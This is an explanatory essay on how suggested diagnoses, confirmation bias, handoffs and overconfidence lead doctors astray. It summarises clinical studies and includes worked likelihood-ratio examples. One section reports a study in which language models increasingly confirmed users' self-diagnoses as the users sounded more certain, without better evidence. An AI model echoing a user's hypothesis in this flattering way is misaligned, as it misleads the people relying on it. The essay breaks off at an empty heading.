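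The raw counts for clots are more striking. Of the 43 labelled patients who turned out to have a clot within 30 days, doctors found the clot in two (5%) during the emergency visit. Of the 1,081 other patients who had a clot, doctors found it in 231 (21%) during the visit. But at the higher rate, doctors would have found clots in about nine of the labelled patients instead of two, so the evidence for late diagnosis is based on a difference of about seven patients. The difference in testing is much more solid, since about 200 labelled patients would otherwise have had a test.

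Ly and colleagues think this kind of anchoring probably explains only a small part of delayed diagnosis. They don't know whether the delays harmed any patients.

### Did the label carry real information?

Nurses tend to write "heart failure" for patients who are more likely to have it. The patients with this label had averaged 0.9 hospital admissions for heart failure in the previous year, compared with 0.5 for the rest. Fewer of them had a fast heart rate (14% against 21%), low oxygen (7% against 13%) or a recent cancer (13% against 16%). These differences also make a clot less likely, so a sensible doctor who never saw the triage note would have tested them for one less often too.

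Statistical adjustment can account for these differences because the database records them, but not for unrecorded details the nurse saw, such as whether the patient was coughing up blood or had two swollen legs rather than one. The nurse may also have known the patient from earlier bouts of heart failure.

To get around this, the study compares how many patients in each group turned out to have a clot within 30 days. If the nurses had been labelling patients who were less likely to have one, the labelled group should have had a lower rate, but the two rates were almost the same. Doctors tested the labelled patients a third less often than the others. Allowing for chance, the labelled patients' clot rate could have been about a fifth lower, but probably not a third lower.

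This is a good argument, but it assumes that clots found within 30 days were already there at the visit. Doctors found 41 of the 43 clots later. Patients admitted with severe heart failure spend days in bed, which can cause a new clot. If that happened more often to the labelled patients, fewer of them had a clot on arrival, and doctors may have been right to test them less. The label may also have done more harm than the figures suggest, because doctors find clots by testing for them, and some of the labelled patients may have had clots that nobody ever found.

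Ly and colleagues can't rule out that the patients themselves anchored the doctors. A man who has had heart failure for years may tell the nurse that it's his heart again and then tell the doctor the same thing. The doctor would still be following an early diagnosis, but it would be the patient's, so removing it from the triage note would change very little.

The label probably did steer some doctors away from a test they would otherwise have ordered, since these explanations would require a fairly large hidden difference in risk, but the study can't settle the question. Two critics, Aberegg and Graham, pointed out that earlier research on anchoring had used numbers, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel, and that a diagnosis is a different kind of anchor. Ly and Song accepted the point in their reply, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), and agreed that controlled experiments would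 be useful.

### Planting a diagnosis

An experiment close to what the critics wanted already existed. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) tested 156 medical students and 44 doctors, one at a time, on a mannequin simulating a heart attack. An experienced physician, speaking as the patient through a loudspeaker, said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness and been sent to hospital. In one version the family doctor had said only that it was an emergency, while in another he had wrongly suspected a pulmonary embolism. Participants had four minutes to assess the patient, or five if they had heard the wrong diagnosis.

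Without a suggested diagnosis, 92% of the students and 95% of the doctors recognised the heart attack. When the family doctor had suggested pulmonary embolism, 27% of the students and 65% of the doctors did, and most of those who went wrong repeated that diagnosis. Some students heard the correct diagnosis instead, and 94% of them got it right, so a correct suggestion helped much less than a wrong one hurt, at least in a case this easy.

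Unlike the veterans' study, this trial shows how much weight the label deserved. Nearly every doctor who heard no diagnosis got the answer right, so the findings were available to anyone who asked, and a guess made over the phone should not have outweighed them. The size of the effect on doctors is less certain. Only 44 took part, and the researchers stopped early because the difference was already clear. Stopping early for that reason tends to exaggerate results. Of the 23 doctors given the misleading diagnosis, 21 either reached the right one or ordered a full electrocardiogram, which would most likely have exposed the mistake before it did harm.

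Referral letters had a much weaker effect in an experiment at Erasmus University. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, gave medical interns six cases written as letters from a family doctor. Two letters suggested the right diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two named only the main complaint. The 39 interns in the main analysis scored 0.57 out of 1 with a correct suggestion, 0.51 with a wrong one and 0.46 with none. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the interns did not score lower with a wrong suggestion than with none.

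The suggestions did shorten the interns' lists of other possible diagnoses, from 1.85 per case without a suggestion to 1.52 with a correct one and 1.42 with a wrong one. A shorter list could matter later, because a doctor whose patient doesn't improve will find it easier to return to a diagnosis already on the list. But the interns wrote the lists only after diagnosing all six cases, so the lists may not match what they had in mind when they made each diagnosis.

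A wrong label did a lot of damage in Basel and none in Rotterdam, perhaps because the Rotterdam letters contained all the findings, whereas the Basel participants had to ask for them. A wrong label may do most harm while the doctor is still deciding what to look for. This explanation is likelier than Staal and colleagues' suggestion that their interns were too inexperienced to rely on fast recognition and so reasoned more carefully. In Basel, the students were misled far more often than the doctors. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, also found no significant difference in anchoring between levels of training when they gave 124 clinicians and trainees medical scenarios that included someone's earlier assessment.

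Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms in place of a specific diagnosis. This might help, but a note can favour a diagnosis without naming it. In *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy* (2019), Popovich and colleagues presented the same facts about a patient in two ways. All the doctors who read the version that leaned towards pulmonary embolism listed it as a possible diagnosis, compared with half of those who read the other version. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), Monick and Zhang reused the case with 39 emergency doctors in Philadelphia and found an effect in the same direction. The leading version opened with textbook cues such as recent surgery and "hemoptysis". The neutral one scattered the same facts through the text and called the hemoptysis "blood-tinged sputum". Both studies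 were small, and a second case in the Philadelphia study couldn't test the effect because hardly anyone thought of the intended disease in either version.

### Handoffs

If a diagnosis becomes harder to question each time a patient changes doctors, patients who are handed over should do worse. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* covers 21,136 emergency visits in Québec City that ended in admission. In about half, one emergency doctor had handed the patient to another. The researchers found no significant link between handoffs and deaths, intensive care or length of stay. Deaths were 11% higher after a handoff, but the plausible range runs from 6% lower to 30% higher, so a modest harm remains possible. The study also didn't look at diagnoses. A handoff can pass on a mistake, but it also brings in a doctor who might notice one, and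 these effects could cancel out.

Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025), in *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, tested the effect of a misleading handover. In a South African simulation centre, 34 doctors took over an anaesthetised patient whose oxygen level began to fall because a plug of mucus had blocked the breathing tube. Half had read that the patient was previously healthy, and half that he had poorly controlled asthma, which suggests an airway spasm. The median time to the right diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups.

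This is weak evidence against momentum, because the simulation stopped 240 seconds after the oxygen began to fall. At least half of each group apparently ran out of time, so the trial was unlikely to detect a delay. About half of each group also ended up favouring airway spasm, whether or not they had read about asthma, and the handover could hardly have misled doctors who would have made that mistake anyway.

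The wording of a handoff can also affect how much of it the next doctor remembers. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, clinicians recalled 77% of the clinical information after a handoff that blamed the patient and 93% after a neutral one. Other kinds of biased wording made no clear difference. None of these handoffs included a wrong diagnosis, and the experiments test only one handoff at a time, so the evidence that diagnostic momentum builds over several handoffs is still mostly anecdotal.

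### When a label deserves trust

Earlier clinicians are often right. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and Beckman, 2017) compared primary care doctors' diagnoses of patients they referred to specialists with the specialists' final diagnoses. The two diagnoses differed substantially in about a fifth of cases. The referring doctors wanted help with these patients, so diagnoses of more routine patients are probably right more often.

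Doctors who judge each suggested diagnosis for themselves don't necessarily do better than doctors who accept every one. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), 38 residents agreed or disagreed with a suggested diagnosis for each of eight written cases. They accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions. They also accepted about 41% of the wrong ones, based on their average scores, although the article's discussion gives 52%.

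Suppose that labels are right 80% of the time, roughly as in the referral study. A doctor who accepts every label is then right in 80% of cases. A doctor with the residents' judgment makes the correct call in 80% of the cases where the label is right and 59% of those where it is wrong:

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.76, or 76%.

So a doctor who thinks about the suggested diagnosis does slightly worse than one who simply accepts it. At this level of skill, independent judgment helps only when suggestions are right less than about 75% of the time. The cases were fairly hard and the residents had 75 seconds for each, so doctors at work may well do better. But van den Berge and colleagues are right that doctors shouldn't ignore suggestions altogether, and would do better to learn to spot when one might be wrong.

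The sum also counts all mistakes equally, although some are worse than others. Wrongly doubting heart failure might lead to a scan the 74-year-old woman didn't need, while wrongly accepting it could kill her. The ward doctor can reasonably start from heart failure and even treat it, but a diagnosis in the chart is not a good reason to skip examining her legs. That diagnosis also deserves more trust if the doctor who wrote it had examined her for signs of a clot than if that doctor had repeated the triage note, and the ward doctor can often find out by asking.

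### From the triage note to the prompt

When a doctor types "74, known heart failure, breathless, BNP high, probably acute heart failure" into a language model, the model receives the hypothesis much as the doctor received the triage label, with the findings but without the reasoning behind it. The model can't tell whether the doctor checked the woman's legs and found nothing or never looked. It should give the hypothesis some weight, because the doctor is probably right and may have seen things that aren't in the prompt. But the doctor may also have taken the idea from the nurse's note. If the model agrees and the doctor pastes its answer into the chart, the next reader will see what looks like one more opinion in favour of heart failure.

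The studies of doctors can't show how a model will respond to such a label. But *When conviction outpaces evidence*, a 2026 study of language models, found something that looks like momentum within a single conversation. The study concerned people who suspect they have ADHD, so the labels came from patients rather than doctors. As the user sounded more convinced over five messages, without offering better evidence, the share of replies that confirmed the diagnosis without adequate support rose from 4.9% to 33.3%. When the user added clinical evidence instead, the share rose only from 4.2% to 7.6%.

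## How does a favoured diagnosis change what doctors look for and what they see?

Once a doctor favours a diagnosis, whether it came from a nurse's note or their own hunch, it can affect the evidence they gather next. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis one already holds. It is one way doctors become anchored, because a doctor who collects only supporting evidence, or interprets everything as support, has little reason to revise the diagnosis.

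The doctor treating the 74-year-old woman could choose tests whose results can't count against heart failure. They could hear faint crackles in her lungs and take them as a sign of heart failure, though crackles have many causes. Or they could examine her and fail to notice that one calf is bigger than the other.

Anchoring and confirmation bias can lead a doctor to the same final diagnosis. Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* that this is a problem for much of the research, because experimenters who suggest a diagnosis and then count wrong answers can't tell the two biases apart. They recommend recording which tests doctors ask for and in what order.

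### Which questions doctors ask

Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students looked for information after making a first diagnosis. Each participant read about a 65-year-old man who had come to a psychiatric hospital after a suspected overdose of sleeping pills and said he was often sad. They had to choose between severe depression and Alzheimer's disease. Alzheimer's was correct, but the researchers had written the case to suggest depression, and 97% of the psychiatrists chose depression.

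The participants then saw 12 short summaries, six pointing to each diagnosis, and could ask for the full text behind as many as they liked. The summaries were equally persuasive, but the full texts contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression, so anyone who read enough of them had good reason to switch.

| What the psychiatrist mostly asked for | Number of psychiatrists | Wrong final diagnosis |
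|---|---|---|
| Information supporting the first diagnosis | 10 | 70% |
| Equal amounts for and against | 32 | 47% |
| Information against the first diagnosis | 33 | 27% |

The gap between 70% and 27% is large, but only ten psychiatrists asked for more supporting than contrary information. On average, the psychiatrists asked for more items against their first diagnosis (4.6) than for it (3.8). Of the 31 who ended up wrong, 24 had asked for at least as much contrary as supporting information. One-sided searching therefore can't explain most of the errors in this experiment. Many of these psychiatrists must have read evidence of Alzheimer's and given it too little weight.

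Mendel and colleagues also did not assign participants to search in a particular way. A psychiatrist who already doubted that the man was depressed would probably ask for more evidence of Alzheimer's and be more willing to change the diagnosis, so doubt could explain part of the gap.

But the experiment made contrary evidence unusually easy to find, because it was already written out and labelled. A doctor with a real patient first has to think of a question that might reveal such evidence, so one-sided searching may be more common in practice than the 13% seen here. In the experiment, it was more common among students (25%) and less experienced psychiatrists.

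The shift from clot tests to BNP tests in Ly's study of veterans' hospitals looks like the same pattern in practice. But in *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, software detected confirmation bias in only 0.7% of the pathologists' wrong diagnoses and anchoring in 10.7%. Such counts depend heavily on how researchers define each bias, but this one doesn't support the idea that confirmation bias causes most errors.

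### A result that fits both diagnoses

A doctor can search diligently and still learn nothing about which of two diagnoses is right if the tests would give the same results under both. The likelihood ratio measures how well a finding separates two diagnoses, and is the probability of the finding if the patient has one of them divided by its probability if the patient has the other. A finding with a ratio of 1 is equally likely under both, so it should not change how strongly the doctor favours either.

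Before any tests, the 74-year-old woman had a 10% chance of having a clot, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose 80% of patients like her would have a high BNP whether a clot or worsening heart failure were making them breathless, because they have chronic heart failure either way. Suppose also that 30% of those with a clot would have one calf more swollen than the other, compared with 10% of those with heart failure alone. These percentages are illustrative.

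| Finding | Probability with a clot | Probability with heart failure alone | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a clot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High BNP | 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |
| Normal BNP | 20% | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| One calf more swollen | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| Calves the same size | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 8% |

For the swollen calf, the sum is:

1 : 9 in favour of a clot, times 3, gives 3 : 9, or 25%.

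The BNP result leaves the odds at 1 to 9 whether it is high or normal, so the doctor could have known before ordering the test that it wouldn't help choose between these two diagnoses. A high result feels like support for heart failure because heart failure predicts it, but the doctor hasn't asked how likely the same result is with a clot.

Suppose the doctor vaguely assumes that only 40% of patients with a clot would have a high BNP. The likelihood ratio then becomes a half, the odds of a clot fall to 1 to 18, and its probability seems to drop from 10% to about 5%. The doctor has become more confident in heart failure because of a result that doesn't help distinguish it from a clot.

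BNP is a useful test for other patients. If someone is breathless and has no history of heart trouble, a normal BNP is good evidence against heart failure. Whether a finding helps to distinguish between diagnoses depends on which ones the doctor is comparing, so a doctor considering only heart failure can't tell whether it helps.

### Is it wrong to test the favourite first?

A busy doctor might reply that heart failure is nine times as likely as a clot, so it makes sense to check for it first. Suppose each condition had its own conclusive test and the doctor wanted a positive result before starting treatment. The doctor would need an average of 1.1 tests per patient if they tested for heart failure first, and 1.9 if they tested for a clot first. Testing for heart failure first would also get most patients the right treatment sooner.

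Mendel and colleagues warn that looking for contrary evidence could lead a doctor to abandon a correct first diagnosis. Their case favoured participants who looked for such evidence, because it led almost everyone to start with the wrong diagnosis.

The busy doctor is right to start with the most likely diagnosis, but testing a favoured diagnosis is different from trying to confirm it. A good test for heart failure can produce evidence against it, as the woman's chest X-ray did when it showed no fluid. A doctor who took that result seriously would have had a reason to consider a clot.

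Saving time doesn't justify the BNP test, because the result would be positive whether heart failure or a clot was causing this woman's symptoms. A positive result also wouldn't rule out a clot, since she has had heart failure for years and could have both. The doctor can still test for heart failure first if the test could show that something else is wrong, but shouldn't stop at a result that a clot would also explain.

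### Reading neutral findings as support

A doctor who orders sensible tests can still misread the results. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) gave 84 family doctors a case with some features of a heart problem and some of a pulled muscle. Doctors who favoured a pulled muscle played down important findings, while those who favoured a heart problem took the same findings as evidence for it. The study can't show which came first, though, because some doctors may have favoured a pulled muscle because of how they read the findings.

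In *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) asked 102 family doctors to read three cases, each with two competing diagnoses. One patient, for example, was breathless because of either heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each case opened with information that favoured one diagnosis, so that the doctors would lean towards it. The case then gave several findings that favoured neither. The doctors rated how far each finding supported one diagnosis over the other and updated their opinion as they went.

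Another 36 doctors rated the same findings in random order, separately from the cases, so they could not start to favour one diagnosis. The researchers measured distortion as the difference between the two groups' ratings.

Like the high BNP, the neutral findings had a likelihood ratio of about 1, but doctors who already favoured a diagnosis tended to rate them as supporting it. On a 21-point scale, the average shift was 1.04 points for doctors with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 for the rest. The error is small for one finding but may build up over a consultation. Doctors who believed more strongly in the leading diagnosis distorted the findings more, so each misread finding could make them more likely to misread the next.

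In the last case, the doctors also read findings that opposed the original diagnosis. Of those who had initially favoured it, 56% stayed with it, and those who had distorted more were more likely to stay. The late findings were the same ones that the researchers had used to steer other doctors towards the rival diagnosis. By the end, everyone had seen three findings for each diagnosis as well as the neutral ones. Unbiased doctors might have split about evenly, so the 56% doesn't necessarily show stubbornness.

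When Kostopoulou's group repeated the experiment with two new sets of doctors, only about a third ended up favouring the diagnosis suggested first. But the distortion of neutral findings appeared again, so it is better established than doctors' refusal to change their minds.

The repeat experiments also asked the doctors to rate the support for each diagnosis separately. On average, doctors mostly underrated how well a finding fitted the rival diagnosis, and hardly exaggerated how well it fitted their favourite. The doctor in the BNP example is right that heart failure explains the result, but makes the same mistake of underestimating how well a clot would explain it too. A second reader could correct this by pointing out that a clot can also raise BNP, but a model that lists reasons to suspect heart failure because the doctor asked for them would leave the mistake uncorrected.

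### Seeing signs that fit

Kostopoulou's doctors rated findings that someone else had already put into words, but with a real patient, the doctor has to recognise the sign first. Psychologist Vicki LeBlanc and her colleagues at McMaster University spent several years studying whether a suggested diagnosis affects this recognition, including in *Believing is seeing* (LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman, 2002).

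*Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli* (Hannah and Brooks, 2006) describes an experiment published in 2001. Medical students and residents looked at textbook photographs of patients with fairly familiar diseases, such as lupus. Before making a diagnosis, they judged how plausible one particular diagnosis was, either the correct one or a believable alternative. Considering a diagnosis shifted the probability of accepting it by 20% to 70%, and participants became more likely to report features that matched it.

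A favoured diagnosis could sometimes reasonably influence what a doctor sees. If a faint mark on the skin is hard to make out and the patient probably has lupus, the mark is more likely to be a lupus rash. But the doctor would be wrong to then treat the rash as fresh evidence of lupus, because that counts the same suspicion twice.

Radiologists can make the same mistake. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, showed experts and novices difficult X-rays together with made-up patient histories. Some histories suggested bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways, and others a normal chest. A history can reasonably affect the diagnosis, but these histories also changed how the radiologists rated the features on the film.

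The effect also occurs with clear images. Hannah and Brooks taught people to sort drawings of four imaginary animals by plain features, such as the number of legs. Before each answer, they asked questions like "How likely is it that this is a ramus?" Participants who said they used a list of features picked a particular wrong species 28% of the time when the question suggested it, compared with 18% when the question suggested the right one.

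In *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features*, LeBlanc (2000) used photographs of patients and heart tracings to look for ways to weaken the effect of a suggested diagnosis. Changing the suggestion's credibility, or following it with a second diagnosis, greatly affected participants' conclusions but had little effect on the signs they reported. Once they had seen the evidence one way, they did not reinterpret it when given a rival diagnosis.

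LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues (2004), in *Limiting the playing field*, found much the same with students who had just learned to diagnose ten conditions from heart tracings. The researchers told some students that the tracing showed one of three named conditions, and others that it could show any of the ten. Naming the likely alternatives did not reduce the suggested diagnosis's influence on the features students identified.

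These participants were mostly students or trainees looking at pictures, so the effect could be smaller in an experienced doctor who can examine the patient again. But it is a problem for any second reader who has only the doctor's description. A doctor who was expecting heart failure, which usually swells both legs, may have written "legs swollen" without noticing that one was much worse. If the second reader mentions a clot, the doctor might reconsider the diagnosis, but the description will stay wrong until someone goes back and compares her calves.

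### Do doctors overlook contrary findings?

The simplest explanation for a missed finding is that the doctor didn't look at it. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, tested this by tracking the eye movements of 19 residents as they read 12 written cases. Each case included a diagnosis supposedly suggested by a colleague, and half of these suggestions were wrong. The residents diagnosed 57% of cases correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong.

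This gap is much bigger than the one among the Rotterdam interns who read referral letters, although both groups had all the findings in front of them. A wrong label can therefore do harm even when the doctor doesn't have to ask for any findings. But every case in the eye-tracking experiment came with a suggestion, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from wrong suggestions misleading residents and how much from correct ones helping them.

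If misled residents ignore contrary findings, they should spend less time looking at findings that support the correct diagnosis. The table shows how long they looked at those findings and at the ones supporting the wrong diagnosis.

| Colleague's suggestion | Resident's diagnosis | Number of observations | Time on findings for the correct diagnosis | Time on findings for the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
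| Correct | Correct | 64 | 4.0 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Correct | Wrong | 48 | 3.9 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Wrong | Correct | 22 | 6.3 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Wrong | Wrong | 88 | 3.9 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Residents who received a wrong suggestion and got the case wrong looked at the contrary findings for 3.9 seconds, about as long as those who received a correct suggestion. The residents who got the case wrong also didn't spend extra time on the findings that favoured the wrong diagnosis. Residents who overturned a wrong suggestion spent longer than the others on the findings that contradicted it.

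The researchers had expected the misled residents to overlook the contrary evidence, but these residents looked at it and didn't use it. The researchers suspect that the residents who overturned the suggestion knew more about the diseases and so recognised which findings mattered. That would agree with Mamede's evidence that knowing the distinguishing findings protects doctors from a planted bias. But the longer looking times come from only 22 observations and varied a lot, and they could equally reflect the effort of working out a new diagnosis.

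Reading a case on a screen also differs from examining a patient because the written case already lists the findings. In *Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations*, nine trainees worked through exam stations about misdiagnosis. When given realistic but misleading background information, they identified the key findings in only 8 of 35 encounters. In 22 of the other 27, they identified the findings once asked directly, without the misleading information.

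These trainees could recognise the signs but had not done so while thinking about something else. The direct question always came second and indicated roughly where to look, so the improvement may have come more from the hint than from removing the misleading background. But a second reader can give the same kind of hint by asking "Is one calf bigger than the other?", even if the doctor has already glanced at both legs.

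## Do doctors know when they are wrong?

A question about the woman's calves can help only if the doctor lets a second reader look at the case. Doctors who are wrong but feel sure have no obvious reason to ask for one, so whether a wrong diagnosis gets a second look depends largely on how well doctors can tell their wrong diagnoses from their right ones.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. About 80% of the diagnoses that a well-calibrated doctor calls 80% certain are correct. If fewer are correct, the doctor is overconfident, and if more are, the doctor is underconfident.

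### Measuring calibration

Aiyer, Higham and Yeung (*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*) reviewed 77 studies in which clinicians rated their confidence in a diagnosis. Some researchers subtract the percentage of correct diagnoses from the average confidence. Others measure resolution, the difference between doctors' confidence when they are right and when they are wrong. Still others check whether confidence and accuracy rise together, across cases or across doctors.

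A physician can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* gives the example of a physician who expects 10% of their first diagnoses to be wrong and is in fact wrong 10% of the time. This physician is well calibrated but may have no idea which 10% are wrong. An example with two invented doctors, each with 100 patients, shows why this matters.

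| | Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A, always | 70% | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Doctor B, when sure | 95% | 70 | 60 (86%) |
| Doctor B, when less sure | 65% | 30 | 10 (33%) |

Both doctors are right in 70 of 100 diagnoses. Doctor A's confidence averages 70%, which matches this accuracy, while Doctor B's averages 86%, which is 16 points too high. But Doctor B could ask for help with the 30 less certain diagnoses and have a chance to correct 20 of the 30 mistakes. Doctor A has no way to choose which patients to ask about. For deciding when to call in a second reader, resolution matters more than the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

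People are overconfident outside medicine too. *Diagnostic error, overconfidence and self-knowledge* (Cassam, 2017) cites older research with multiple-choice questions in which people who said they were 100% sure were right about 80% of the time, and those who said they were 90% sure were right about 70% of the time.

### Easier and harder cases

The best-known experiment on doctors is by Meyer, Singh and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2013. (A different Meyer ran the mannequin trial in Basel.) They asked 118 American internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received each case in stages, from the history to the decisive test. At each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

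The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 out of 10 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. If 10 means 100% certain, they overestimated their accuracy by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. These gaps are rough, because a rating of 6.4 might only mean "fairly confident". It is more telling that accuracy fell by nine tenths from the easier cases to the harder ones while confidence fell by less than one point.

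Before seeing the decisive test, the doctors also said what further help they would want. More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. On the harder cases, doctors asked for reference materials more often, but according to *Bold and Wrong*, an article about the experiment, they mostly did not seek more tests or consultations.

Newer studies find a smaller and less regular gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 10 on seven cases. On the case they found easiest, 70% were right and average confidence was 7.2. On the hardest, 35% were right and average confidence was 6.3, slightly higher than on another case that 54% got right. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, a 2026 study, participants were overconfident at every stage of training,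 but on ten melanoma cases the gap was only 6.4 percentage points, with confidence at 69.2% and accuracy at 62.8%. In 12.1% of the melanoma cases, though, they missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing.

Doctors can also judge their own accuracy fairly well. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, they were more confident about acute ear infections, which they diagnosed more accurately, than about fluid behind the eardrum or normal eardrums. Aiyer's review includes studies that found underconfidence as well as overconfidence, but calibration was seldom good in the 33 studies that analysed it.

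In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) gave 72 final-year medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 hospital internists nine cases each from a set of 36, all difficult. They counted an answer as correct if the true diagnosis appeared anywhere in the participant's list. Agreement between confidence and correctness was 0.314, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.285 for the internists, slightly below the students' 0.349.

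When confidence and correctness did not match, the internists were overconfident in 36% of cases, the residents in 41% and the students in 25%. In the rest, they had the right diagnosis on their list but doubted it. The study is therefore good evidence that doctors can't tell when they are right, but weak evidence that they are generally too sure of themselves. Friedman and colleagues measured confidence indirectly, by asking how likely participants were to seek help at that point, so a conscientious doctor who always checks would look underconfident.

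### Evidence from autopsies

Written cases have known answers but don't involve real patients, for whom an autopsy can supply the answer. *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?* (Podbregar, Voga and Krivec, 2001) compared diagnoses made before death with autopsy diagnoses for 126 people who had died in an intensive care unit. The researchers used medical records to sort the diagnoses made before death by their degree of certainty. *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit*, a conference abstract of the same work, has the fuller results.

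| Certainty before death | Autopsy fully confirmed the diagnosis | New finding, treatment probably unaffected | New finding that would probably have changed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.3% | 31.0% | 8.7% |
| Minor doubt | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Major doubt | 34.2% | 55.3% | 10.5% |

People often overstate this study by quoting it as showing that doctors who are completely certain are wrong 40% of the time. In most of that 40%, the autopsy found an additional condition that would probably not have changed the treatment, and the doctors may well have been right about the main problem. The more worrying figure is the 8.7%, which is almost as high as the rate among patients whose doctors had serious doubts.

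But that comparison rests on 12 patients, about five of whom had a "certain" diagnosis, so it could easily miss a real difference. Podbregar and colleagues conclude that certainty did not predict the autopsy findings, and report no significant differences between the groups. Yet the share of diagnoses fully confirmed ranged from 60% to 34%, and by a chi-squared test on counts that fit their percentages, differences this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Certainty was probably related to whether the diagnosis was complete.

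*Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, an evidence review for AHRQ, the US government's health research agency, covers many more autopsies. It estimates that in 2000 between 3.8% and 7.9% of autopsies revealed a misdiagnosis that may have affected the outcome, depending on the share of deaths that were autopsied. It concludes that clinicians cannot reliably predict which autopsies will reveal something important.

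Autopsy studies leave out the patients who lived. A patient whose doctor is confident and right will usually get the right treatment, and is therefore less likely to die and end up in the study than a patient whose doctor is confident and wrong. These studies show that confident doctors can be badly wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often confident doctors are wrong across all patients.

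### Does overconfidence cause errors?

Berner and Graber (2008), in *Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine*, argue that doctors underestimate how often they are wrong, partly because of their own psychology and partly because the medical system encourages it. They accept that doctors make most diagnoses quickly and automatically, and that most of these are right. But they argue that overconfidence can cause errors, because a doctor who feels sure may skip a test, depart from a guideline or ignore a decision aid. *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* suggests that overconfidence may also lead to premature closure.

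This is plausible, but Cassam points out that a correlation between confidence and error would not establish it, because missing knowledge could produce both. A doctor who doesn't know that a clot can raise BNP will get the 74-year-old woman's diagnosis wrong and see no reason to doubt it. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* suggests that doctors need the same knowledge to judge their confidence as to make the diagnosis. But Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mamede's group in which residents' medical knowledge was not directly associated with their calibration.

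Confidence can also rise for reasons that have little to do with being right. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* recounts an experiment by Oskamp in which clinicians learned about a single patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially with each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly. Aiyer and colleagues also report that extra patient information raised clinicians' confidence even when it had no diagnostic value. The woman's high BNP is an example of such information.

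Overconfidence is probably a better explanation for why errors persist than for how they begin. The triage note and the woman's history lead her doctor to think of heart failure, and would do so even if the doctor were unsure of themselves. Confidence matters at the next step, when the doctor decides whether to keep looking.

#### Would a well-calibrated doctor pass these tests?

Hard cases can make even a perfectly calibrated doctor look overconfident. Suppose 100 women have the same history and early findings, and 90 have heart failure while ten have a clot. A doctor who diagnoses heart failure every time with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time, so their confidence matches their accuracy. But if a researcher looking for a hard case picks one of the ten women with a clot, the doctor scores 0% accuracy with 90% confidence.

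Meyer and Singh's harder cases were probably a bit like this, since only about one answer in 17 was correct. The 58-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of overconfidence in ordinary practice. But the doctors also received examination findings and test results, and any that didn't fit the favoured diagnosis should have made them less sure. The doctors were also too confident on the easier cases. Written cases may distort confidence in other ways. Aiyer and colleagues mention a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

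#### Doctors seldom hear about their mistakes

If someone on the ward later finds the woman's clot, the emergency doctor may never hear about it. Aiyer and colleagues write that clinicians who get no clear feedback can carry on as if the feedback had been positive. Autopsies used to provide some feedback, but AHRQ reports that by 1994 American hospitals performed them after fewer than 6% of non-forensic deaths.

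This changes who should fix the problem, though it doesn't show that doctors are well calibrated. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, randomised 125 interns and found that feedback improved their calibration. Just warning doctors about overconfidence seems less promising. Cassam argues that overconfidence is hard to notice in oneself, because someone too sure of their judgment will also be too sure that the warning is about other people.

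#### Confidence helps doctors act

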